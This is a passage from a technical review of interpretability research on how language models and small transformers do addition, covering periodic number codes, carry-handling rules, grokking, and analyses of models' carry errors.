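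This narrows Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining is crucial. When they trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, they found no short waves, and the model reached 94.4% accuracy, with many answers off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54%, but 100% when they gave it fixed number vectors from a pretrained model. However, all their numbers were single tokens, a case in which Fu and colleagues would not expect periodic codes to appear reliably.

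The periods depend on the number base. Probes could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 from networks trained on base-15 sums, but found none in networks trained on base-16 sums. Fu and colleagues attribute the base-16 result to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor. Their probes read the token vectors before any layer has processed them, so a low score doesn't rule out periodic codes deeper in a network.

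### Does a more precise code mean better answers?

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number vectors. A probe built from sine waves could use the models' internal states to identify numbers in ordinary prose, including numbers it had not been trained on. It was over 90% accurate in most tests. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on others, except at the first and last layers.

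Štefánik and colleagues also argue that the precision of the periodic code determines whether the answer is right. In Llama 3.2 3B, their probes read the correct result more often when the model went on to answer correctly. Pushing the model's state towards the periodic code of the correct result fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. But this intervention supplies the answer, so it can't show that an imprecise code caused the error. A better test was to skip the layers in which the probe's reading got worse. This improved accuracy in four of six cases without supplying the answer. Neither experiment covered addition, on which one of their tested models made no mistakes.

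Models that share a periodic code don't necessarily rely on it equally. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that reads and writes one digit at a time. In each model, they found a small set of directions that control the answer, then kept only the 11 that best matched the periodic code. These recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Gemma also arranges totals in a visible circle by last digit, but pushing its state along the circles produced the intended answer only about 5% of the time, which is chance, compared with 52% in Llama. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered only about 7% alone, so it needs both sets together, and the circle is a poor description of what controls its answer.

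### One mechanism or two?

A neuron that responds to one last digit may get its input from a circular code for the total. Suppose the neuron's input weights point towards the position of 5 on the circle of period 10. Its input for a total *n* is then cos(2π(*n* − 5)/10), which is 1 for totals ending in 5, about 0.81 for those ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron is active only for totals ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder heuristic. A threshold on a wave with a much longer period gives a range heuristic, such as the neuron for results between 150 and 180. Conversely, ten neurons can together produce a circle if each responds to a different last digit and outputs that digit's position on the circle.

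The 28 neurons in Llama fit both accounts. They are few, each responds to a recognisable pattern, and the model fails without them, as the heuristic account predicts. They also combine into positions on circles, as the rotation account predicts. The two accounts therefore probably describe one mechanism at different levels, at least for last digits, though they still differ on several points.

| | Bag of heuristics | Rotation |
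|---|---|---|
| What it describes | When each neuron is active | How the model arranges numbers and totals |
| How two numbers combine | Through many rules, each for some of the pairs | Through one operation for all pairs |
| What a new pair requires | Rules learned from similar pairs | Accurate codes for both numbers |
| Main causal evidence | Removing neurons that match a prompt | Replacing number vectors with fitted ones |
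| Main weakness | Loose labels from a long list of candidates | Nobody has isolated the rotation in these models |

The accounts make different predictions about, for example, remainders after division by numbers such as 3 and 7. Nikankin and colleagues included these remainders among their heuristics, but circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 give no reason to expect them. Fu and colleagues could read them from the number vectors with accuracy only close to chance, and Arora and colleagues found the same in Llama's neurons. The remainder heuristics were therefore probably among the weaker labels that Nikankin and colleagues assigned.

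Finding periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the neurons doesn't show that a model adds by rotating number codes, because any pattern that depends only on the last digit, including a plain table of 100 last-digit rules, is mathematically a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Comparing the original studies doesn't answer the question either, even though both included GPT-J and Pythia. GPT-J got 23% of the sums right in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions, and 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. A fairer comparison would fit both descriptions to the same neurons on half of the sums and see which better predicts their activity on the other half.

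The harder disagreement is about how the model gets from the two numbers to their total. One test would be to set the code of the first number halfway between those for 36 and 37 and add 59. If the model rotates the code, the code of the total should land halfway between those for 95 and 96. If it uses separate rules with sharp thresholds, the code should jump from one to the other. A smooth result would be less decisive than a jump, because many broad, overlapping rules could also move the total gradually.

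## When does a network trained only on equations learn the carrying method?

Small networks trained only on equations are easier to study than language models, because their training sums are known and they have few enough parts to examine one by one. Some of these networks learn an exact method, while others trained on similar sums learn one that fails on particular carries.

### Memorising first, generalising later

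The simplest case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8+6=2. Every number is a single token and nothing carries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table of such sums and tested them on the rest. The networks could get every training pair right while doing no better than chance on the held-out pairs. With much more training, accuracy on the held-out pairs sometimes rose to 100%, an effect the paper calls "grokking". Networks that had seen less of the table needed more training to generalise.

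Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs. The network places each number on several circles and adds by rotation, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. As in the earlier example, each circle gives the correct remainder the highest score, whether or not the pair appeared in training. On one circle, the correct remainder scores 1 and the runner-up 0.998. But the numbers go round each circle a different number of times, so the circles have different runners-up, and their combined scores separate the correct answer clearly.

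Nanda and colleagues found this periodic code in both the network's weights and its activity, then tested the explanation by ablation. Removing the frequencies the method uses ruined the answers, while removing the others did no harm. This is much better evidence of an exact procedure than anyone has for GPT-J.

The rotation method formed gradually, well before accuracy on held-out pairs rose. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built up the method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the memorised answers as noise that interferes with the general method until training removes it. A network can therefore contain most of an exact method while still scoring on held-out pairs as if it had only memorised.

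Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training pairs, but only a middle range of sizes gives good answers on new pairs. If the weights start too large, the network fits the training pairs first and reaches the middle range later, as weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Liu and colleagues could remove the delay on arithmetic tables and produce one on images, text and molecules, so a delay doesn't show that a network has found an exact method.

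### Two methods with the same accuracy

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied often add by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle, rather than by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8+6 and 1+1 both equal 2. The numbers 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. For 1+1, the point lies at 30°, directly opposite. Both points are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2, so a network can read the answer from the line. The paper calls this method the Pizza algorithm because these lines divide the circle into slices, and it calls the rotation method the Clock.

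The averaging method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, as 2 and 8 are. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the total. With a modulus of 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many are nearly so, and for those the signal is faint. A network can compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run multiple imperfect copies of the method in parallel. Each copy is unreliable for certain pairs, but together they can get every pair right, much like a bag of heuristics.

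Small changes in the width of a network or the strength of its attention could switch the network abruptly from one method to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. Even if that is right, a perfect score doesn't show how a particular network combines the two numbers.

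### One layer and three columns

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied ordinary addition, which involves carries. They trained a one-layer network on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. The network read and wrote one digit at a time, starting with the highest. The loss (the error that training tries to reduce) fell at different times for different answer digits, which suggested that the network computes each digit separately. The network also starts the calculation late, since replacing everything it had computed before the "=" sign with averages didn't make its answers worse.

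They explain a middle digit, such as the thousands, by three attention heads that each look at one column:

- one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry;
- another checks whether the hundreds digits produce a carry or add up to exactly 9;
- another checks whether the tens digits produce a carry.

The last check matters only when the hundreds add up to 9. Ablating the head for the thousands digits raised the loss on problems without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez think the MLP layer then looks up the answer from the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible combinations, but say they haven't proved this experimentally.

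A network that processes three columns at a time can't account for a carry that comes from further away. This network did well on sums like 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one column whose digits add up to 9, but was unreliable on sums like 445+555=1000, where it passes through two such columns.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a similar one-layer network, which failed on 12,621 of a million five-digit test sums. This is close to what the explanation predicts. In a million random five-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more columns of 9 about 13,500 times, so if the test sums were random, the network would get roughly this score by failing on nearly all of those sums and almost no others. Their example fits the explanation less well. The network answered 901 to 555+446, when the correct answer is 1001. The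 hundreds digit depends on only three columns, so according to the explanation the network should have got it right, but it gave 9 instead of 0.

### Resolving carries from left to right

Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training examples to make rare cases more common, mainly by changing digits so that more columns added up to 9. Of the 46 networks, 29 failed on fewer than ten of a million test questions. They could solve sums such as 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003, in which a carry from the units passes through eight columns.

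A network that writes the highest digit first must settle such a carry before it writes anything. The rule that Quirke and colleagues derived from their networks first puts each column into one of three classes:

- 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, so that it certainly carries;
- 0 if they add up to 8 or less, so that it certainly doesn't;
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to exactly 9.

In the units column, a 9 counts as 0 because no carry can arrive from the right. The rule then combines the classes from left to right:

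combine(*X*, *Y*) = *Y* if *X* is U, and *X* otherwise

For the two sums used earlier to illustrate carry chains, this gives:

| Sum | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Combined | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4567+5433 | U | U | U | 1 | 1 | 10000 |
| 4567+5432 | U | U | U | 0 | 0 | 9999 |

The rule is exact for numbers of any length, although it processes the digits in the opposite order to the school method. An automated search found components for each step of the rule in all 27 accurate networks that could add. The search looked for parts that matched the rule, so this alone is modest evidence that the networks follow it. Two further experiments are more convincing. In a five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components and set the rest to their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when the 48 components were chosen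 at random. With a harsher replacement for the other components, it retained 62%, so the original 48 probably don't include everything that matters.

Quirke and colleagues also used activation patching on four networks. When they inserted activity from a sum with a different deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed. Control patches that kept the carry the same didn't have this effect. No single component was necessary, because several contained the same information. They haven't established whether any one attention head identifies the column that decides the carry.

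Even these networks use a rough rule that is sometimes wrong. Those that also subtract start to predict the sign of the answer from the first digit alone, since a number that begins with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger one.

### Which layer does which step

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, examined how smaller networks add numbers of up to three digits with totals below 1,000. There are 500,500 such sums. His main networks produce all the answer digits at once, so they can't use one answer digit to work out the next.

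In the two-layer networks, the first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals below 10 from the rest. It also treats a total of 9 as a special case, as in the three-class rule. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns need a carried 1, and the last MLP layer adds it.

Ablating the last MLP layer had the effect expected from this division. On sums where only the tens column carried, the hundreds digit was right 14% of the time and one too low the other 86%. On sums without carries, every digit was still right at least 90% of the time. In one network, Kruthoff found about 86 of the layer's 128 neurons whose removal left sums without carries unaffected but made the network miss every carry. Ablating the most important attention head in the second layer made the network add a 1 to many columns that didn't need it, while still adding one wherever it should.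 On sums without carries, this error occurred 48% of the time in the hundreds and 69% in the tens, with large differences between networks.

A network that writes its answer one digit at a time divided the steps in the same way. Kruthoff also looked for similar structures in three language models, Alpaca 7B, Llemma 7B and Zephyr 7B, using 1,000 four-digit sums. Ablating two attention heads in Llemma reduced its accuracy from 87% to 30%. In one of its later layers, the internal states for an answer digit were grouped by whether the digit needed a carry. He calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Any method of addition has to bring the two numbers' digits together, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that Llemma uses the carrying method, and the grouping doesn't show that it uses the information about carries.

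### Learning the highest digit first

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) studied the order in which networks learn the digits of a sum. The main task was to add four numbers below 1,000, as in 349+102+382+907=1740, using a six-layer network with 10.6 million weights and a million random examples. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whereas a person learning column addition would master the units first because they need no carry.

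The networks learned in this order even when they wrote the units digit first. They also learned faster when they wrote the highest digit first, whereas Lee and colleagues had found the reverse for sums of two numbers with the same kind of network. The number of terms may explain part of the difference, since two numbers have 100 possible combinations of units digits and four have 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The leading digit of one number gives some information about the leading digit of the total, but the number's units digit alone gives none about the total's units digit. If two numbers are random and we know that one ends in 9, all ten endings of the total are still equally likely. But if we also know that the units column produced no carry, the other number must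 end in 0 and the total must end in 9. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning the higher digits leads a network to represent the carries, which then make the lower digits learnable.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network that wrote the units first then never learned the hundreds, tens or units, and got each wrong about 90% of the time, as random guessing would. Randomising the units digit instead did not harm its learning of the other digits. Random answers could have disrupted training in some general way, so the researchers also kept the correct answers and stopped training the network on the thousands digit. Its accuracy on the lower digits still stayed at chance.

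The network learned the digits in much the same order with other random starting weights, and so did networks of 20 and 100 million parameters and the language model Pythia-1B after further training on the task. With two other ways of encoding position, the network learned the higher digits but still hadn't learned the units after more than two million training steps. In multiplication by a single digit, though, the network learned the units early while also working down from the highest digit.

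The networks' answers clustered around the correct total before the lower digits were right. The errors were roughly bell-shaped, and their spread narrowed from hundreds to about 20 or less during training. This resembles the size estimate in a bag of heuristics, but the trained networks may not use one. The networks of Quirke and colleagues also work from left to right, and they use an exact rule. Zhao and colleagues didn't examine their networks' internals, so we can't tell from the learning order alone which method the networks ended up using.

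### Hard carries, similar numbers and totals near 1,000

Zhao and colleagues also tested networks on sums that rarely appear in random training data. They trained the networks to add two, three or four numbers, units digit first, and tested only saved versions that scored above 97% on ordinary sums. In the hard-carry test, every column produces the largest possible carry, as in 999+999. In the second test, all the numbers share their hundreds and tens digits, as in 314+316+311+319. In the third, the total lies within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, as in 890+109=999.

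| Test | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carries | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Same hundreds and tens digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Totals near a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

For two numbers, the hard-carry test is easier than its name suggests, because most of its columns would produce a carry without receiving one from the right. Totals near 1,000 are a better test of carry chains. In 467+533=1000, the carry from the units must pass through two columns that add up to 9, while 467+532=999 has no carries. The two-number network failed on about one in 50 of these sums, compared with one in 10,000 of the hard-carry sums.

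The scores for two numbers may also be weak evidence of accuracy on unseen sums. If Zhao and colleagues again drew a million random examples, about 63% of the million possible pairs were in the training data. Four numbers have a trillion possible combinations, so almost every test sum must have been new. Accuracy of at least 95% on these sums rules out a stored table, but an exact method should do better. Some errors may have occurred because Zhao and colleagues, by default, drew each digit at random according to the network's probabilities, which occasionally selects a wrong digit even when the right one is the most likely.

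### Which conditions matter?

The number of layers has the clearest effect on carrying. A two-layer network that Quirke and colleagues trained to add five-digit numbers made no mistakes in a million sums, while a one-layer network trained for twice as many steps made 12,621. Even if the million sums were random, about 45 of them would contain a carry that starts in the units and passes through every other column. Kruthoff's two-layer networks also reached perfect accuracy, but his one-layer networks did not. A second layer can combine what the first has computed about separate columns, so the network no longer needs one attention head for each column in a chain of carries.

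Quirke and colleagues gave a one-layer network four or five heads instead of three, and this didn't reduce the loss. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that networks with more than three heads add effectively, but that long carry chains were hard to learn when each head covered only three neighbouring digits. The two results may be compatible, because a network can solve most random sums without handling long chains.

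The share of possible sums in the training data matters more when the network can't break numbers into digits. In modular addition, each number is a single token, so the network has to learn about each one separately. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on almost a third of the possible sums. Quirke and Barez's network could learn from digit columns, and they trained it on less than 0.02% of the possible five-digit sums. Kruthoff never saw delayed generalisation in his digit-by-digit networks.

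Regularisation, which discourages overfitting, also seems less important for learning to carry than for learning modular addition. When Kruthoff switched off weight decay, his two-layer networks still reached perfect accuracy and appeared to carry. However, he kept dropout, which disables random units during training, so the networks were still regularised.

Quirke and colleagues' accurate networks wrote the highest digit first, so a network doesn't need to write the units digit first to learn the carrying method. Writing the units digit first doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the method either, as the test near 1,000 shows. That order helped Lee and colleagues' network learn from fewer examples, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest this advantage may not extend to sums of four numbers.

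The effect of rare carries in the training data is harder to isolate. Extra carry chains made a one-layer network learn faster but didn't lower its loss, so they can't make up for missing depth. Kruthoff's networks needed no extra chains, but chains were already common in his data, where a carry passes through a tens column whose digits add up to 9 in about 4% of all sums. Each further column that adds up to 9 makes a chain ten times rarer, so a network trained on random ten-digit sums would see a carry pass from the units through all nine other columns about once in two billion examples. None of these studies reports training the same multi-layer network on long numbers with and without extra chains, so they don't show how many examples it needs to handle the longest chains.

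## Which sums do the learned rules get wrong?

Wrong answers are better evidence of a model's method than right ones. Answering 94 to 36+59 suggests an imprecise estimate of the total, whereas 85 could come from a missed carry or a size estimate that is too low. Recent language models make few mistakes on short sums of two numbers, so researchers studying errors usually give them more numbers to add, or sums with awkward carries.

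### Errors of exactly ten or a hundred

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For example, when asked for 132+238+324+139, which is 833, Llama is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of many more numbers.

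A model that relied on a single rough estimate of the total would usually miss by 1 or 2. Adding a rule for the last digit would explain the answer 823, which is exactly ten too low, but not 633, which is 200 too low. If Llama's estimates were often that far off, the tens digit would usually be wrong too. A missed carry doesn't explain 633 either, because the hundreds digits alone add up to 7, so the answer would still be in the 700s. Levy and Geva compare such errors to misreading one digit of the input.

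They also asked Llama which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A model that compares estimated sizes should do best when the hundreds differ, because those numbers are furthest apart.

To find out how language models represent numbers, Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps a model's internal state to a position on a circle of ten positions. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes read every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle of 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. This test is much harder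 because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, so the models may still represent a number's overall size.

The digit codes also affect the output. In prompts such as "375+0=", the researchers moved the code for the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the answer to 325. Only the intended digit changed in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on its place, and about half of the answers were at least close. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time.

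The swaps of digit-specific neurons described earlier support the same view. Baeumel and colleagues repeated them in other models. The answer changed as intended in 44 to 54% of additions in Olmo 2 7B, but in only 15 to 34% of those in Llama 3 70B.

A model could produce these results without storing each digit separately. A number's tens digit roughly gives its position on a circle of period 100, so a probe could recover the digit from the periodic codes that other researchers found. The errors are evidence against a single size estimate, but they are compatible with several partial codes, any one of which can be wrong while the others are right.

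Levy and Geva also report that Llama correctly adds seven two-digit numbers about half the time, although almost none of these sums can have been in its training text.

### Looking one column ahead

A model that writes the highest digit first has to work out any carry before it writes anything. In 147+255=402, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the first digit is 3 or 4 depends on whether the units carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one column ahead. They would then have to guess whenever the digits in that column add up to 9.

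This would rarely matter for two numbers. Of the 100 pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. With one further column to the right, a model that always guessed "no carry" would therefore fail on

0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%

of random sums, and one that guessed at random would fail on 5%. Baeumel and colleagues give a predicted accuracy of 97.4%, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, whereas 9 is the most common. With random digits, their rule gives 95%. Without a solved example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got the first digit right 92.2% of the time, Mistral 7B 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.8%. The last figure is above either prediction.

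The researchers then tested 100 sums of each kind. The table gives the accuracy of the first digit.

| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252+163=415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246+155=401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
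| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur where the proposal predicts, but there are fewer than it predicts. A model that had no information from the units column couldn't distinguish the last two kinds of sum. It would include a carry equally often in both, so its two accuracies should add up to about 100%, however often it carried. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so these models must get some information from the units column.

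The probe results are consistent with this. While Gemma 2 9B and Mistral were writing the first digit, probes predicted the units digit of the answer correctly less than 24% of the time, which is low, though random guessing would give about 10%.

A wrong first digit can also affect the digits after it. For 246+155=401, a model that has written 3 as the first digit tends to continue with 91, although the correct tens digit is 0 after the carry from the units. The answer 391 has the right last digit and is ten too low, whereas 301 would be a hundred too low. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model reduces the numerical error. If so, its later digits depend on something like an estimate of the sum's size as well as on their own columns.

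### Which neurons carry the carry?

Baeumel and colleagues report that when Gemma 2 9B is about to write the hundreds digit, it has a large group of neurons that respond to the hundreds digits. It also has a group for the tens, which is large only in layers 28 to 31, and none for the units. This would fit a model that looks one column ahead.

To test the tens group, *Lookahead* copied the group's activity from 347+482=829, where the tens produce a carry, into 347+231=578, where they don't. The probability of a first digit of 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of a 6 rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that the group passes on a direct carry. The experiment didn't include carries from further away, so it doesn't show that the model ignores them.

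Llama 3 8B works differently within a three-digit token. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped its tens group in the same way, the new digit appeared mostly without its carry, as in the units swap described earlier, so carry information must come mostly from elsewhere in the network.

Llama also got all 200 sums with tens adding up to 9 right, so it isn't limited to one column when it writes the whole answer as a single token. The difficulty returns when the answer spans several tokens. In 111382+111634=223016, the model has to write 223 before 016, and a carry that starts in the tens determines the 3. Llama 3 70B got this digit right in only 48% of such sums, compared with 67% when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79% when there were no carries. Lookahead isn't the only problem, since the model made many errors even without carries.

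### Why more numbers are harder

With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger than 1. Four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3, so when a column's digits add up to a total ending in 7, 8 or 9, the carry out of that column depends on the carry into it. In 186+261+198+256=901, the tens digits add up to 28. The carry into the hundreds is 2 if the carry from the units is 0 or 1, and 3 if it is 2 or 3.

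For *k* numbers, up to ten, the largest carry is *k* − 1, and the last digit of a column total is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The next column therefore leaves the carry undecided in (*k* − 1)/10 of cases. If the model chooses at random between the two possible carries, its accuracy on the first digit is

1 − (*k* − 1)/20

which is 95% for two numbers, 85% for four and 55% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues' own predictions, again with equally likely totals, are 97.4%, 87.8% and 55.5%. They report that Mistral and the Gemma models stay close to this falling line, and drop further below it with eight or more numbers.

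However, most of the predicted fall comes from choosing the carry at random. If the tens of four numbers add up to 27, the units must add up to at least 30 to produce an extra carry, which happens only about 2% of the time. A model that always chose the more likely carry would get about 95% of four-number sums right, even if it looked only one column ahead. Accuracy near 85% therefore implies a second weakness, such as poor guesses or uncertainty about the column total.

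### A carry that isn't a whole number

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Shape of Addition* that the model uses all the columns to the right, but imprecisely. They define a column's "carry potential" as the sum of everything to its right, divided by the column's place value. In 123+392+136, the parts to the right of the hundreds are 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151, so the potential is 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1.

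This resembles the size estimate in the earlier example of 36+59, applied to one part of the sum at a time. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some error and then rounds down. If the true value is 1.51, only an error of about half a unit can change the carry. If it is 1.02, an error of −0.03 is enough. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let δ be the part of the potential after the decimal point. The chance of a wrong carry is then approximately

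*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. This chance is highest near whole numbers and lowest halfway between them.

The researchers tested the formula by giving Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that one error could not cause another. The error rate had the predicted peaks near 1 and 2, and a curve with σ of about 0.05 fitted the data fairly well (*R*² = 0.80). Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B gave similar values. In a sample of 705 errors at the fifth digit, 93% were off by one.

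σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the model can make mistakes even when the potential is halfway between two whole numbers. On this account, adding more numbers is harder because the estimate becomes less precise, not because the next column leaves more cases undecided.

"Noise" here stands for whatever makes the estimate too high for one sum and too low for another. It doesn't mean that the same sum gets different answers, since the model's output involved no random sampling. The formula describes how large the errors are but doesn't identify what causes them.

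Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry directly. They took sums in which the column's own digits give a 3, so that the answer digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They pushed the model's final state along the line between the average states for these two cases. One sum had a potential of 1.96, and the model had wrongly written 5. A push of about 0.1 towards the lower carry corrected it. Another sum had a potential of 1.62, well inside the range for a carry of 1, and needed a push of about 0.5 the other way to change the answer digit from 4 to 5. Wen and colleagues report the size of push needed for only four sums, but the order of these sizes fits a continuous scale.

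One of Quirke and colleagues' equation-only addition networks showed the same pattern of errors in a version saved before training finished. The fully trained version had more clearly separated groups of internal states. A blurred carry may therefore be a stage in learning an exact method, at least in small networks.

### Can the right digit be recovered?

If the model rounds a nearly correct estimate the wrong way, its internal state might still contain enough information to fix the answer. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column's own total and another to read the carry potential. When no plausible carry could explain the model's digit, they replaced that digit with the one the two probes implied. They allowed a tolerance of 0.1 in the potential to avoid changing digits in borderline cases.

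In Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. A simpler probe, trained to give the correct digit directly, did almost as well, with 89.1% of digits correct.

The gain is small. In a follow-up test without the tolerance, the two probes together got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the carry probe's reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the other probe's reading with the column's true total raised it only to 90.5%. The model's final state therefore records the column's own digits better than the carry.

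Wen and colleagues conclude that the model retains the correct information when it makes a mistake. That holds for some errors, but the method failed to correct about 70% of the errors. The probes may also detect information that the model doesn't use.

### Errors in multiplication

Long multiplication also ends in column sums with carries, so a noisy carry might explain its errors too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in *Close enough?*, using five small models and 16,991 problems. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting noise curve did worse than assuming a constant error rate. Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition, up to 17 in 99 × 99, and the model must work out several partial products first.

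In the tens column, 92.7% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, against about 44% expected by chance. This counts against off-by-one carries there, because changing a digit by 1 always changes its parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks the digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit a code with period 2. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one. The parity effect in the tens column was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, so it isn't a general feature of how language models multiply.

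### Which explanation fits the carry errors better?

Under both the lookahead and noise explanations of addition errors, a model usually adds a column's own digits correctly but gets the carry wrong. Both predict errors where the columns to the right come close to a multiple of ten. Zhao and colleagues found that small networks trained only on equations did worse on totals near 1,000 than on sums where every column carries, which fits both explanations.

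Neither account fully explains Llama's preference for 633 over 831, since an error of 200 is too large to come from a carry that is off by one. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 gives the right answer slightly weaker support when it makes a mistake, but this doesn't favour either account.

The noise explanation does better on the two hard rows of the table for two-number sums. With σ at 0.05 and random units digits, it predicts an accuracy of about 69% when there is a carry from the units and 76% when there isn't. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The match is partly luck, because σ comes from a different model adding three numbers. Mistral and Gemma 2 9B did better with the carry than without it, so their estimates would also have to run slightly high. Still, unlike strict one-column lookahead, the noise explanation allows for partial success on these sums.

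A sharper test would compare sums with similar carry potentials but different digits in the next column. The table gives the predicted error rate for the first digit, assuming that lookahead guesses are random and noise has a σ of 0.05.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | Errors under lookahead | Errors under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361+231=592 | 9 | 0.92 | 50% | 5% |
| 368+238=606 | 9 | 1.06 | 50% | 12% |
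| 369+229=598 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 361+241=602 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |

The existing results don't settle this. The 100 sums with a direct carry from the tens probably included about 20 whose tens digits add up to exactly 10. The noise explanation predicts two or three errors across all 100, and the models made none or one.

The errors collected for *AI-rithmetic* might be enough to show whether models look only one column ahead or compute carries imprecisely. In six models from 2024 and 2025, the most common carry errors were adding a carry where the column total was 9 and missing one where it was 10. These totals include any carry from the right, so a total of 10 may come from 5+5, or from 4+5 and a carry. In only about half of these borderline columns do the digits add up to 9 on their own. If nearly all the errors are in that half, the models look only one column ahead. If the models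 are wrong just as often on sums such as 361+241 and 369+229, where the tens digits add up to 10 and 8, an imprecise carry is the better explanation.

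## Do the learned rules work on longer numbers?

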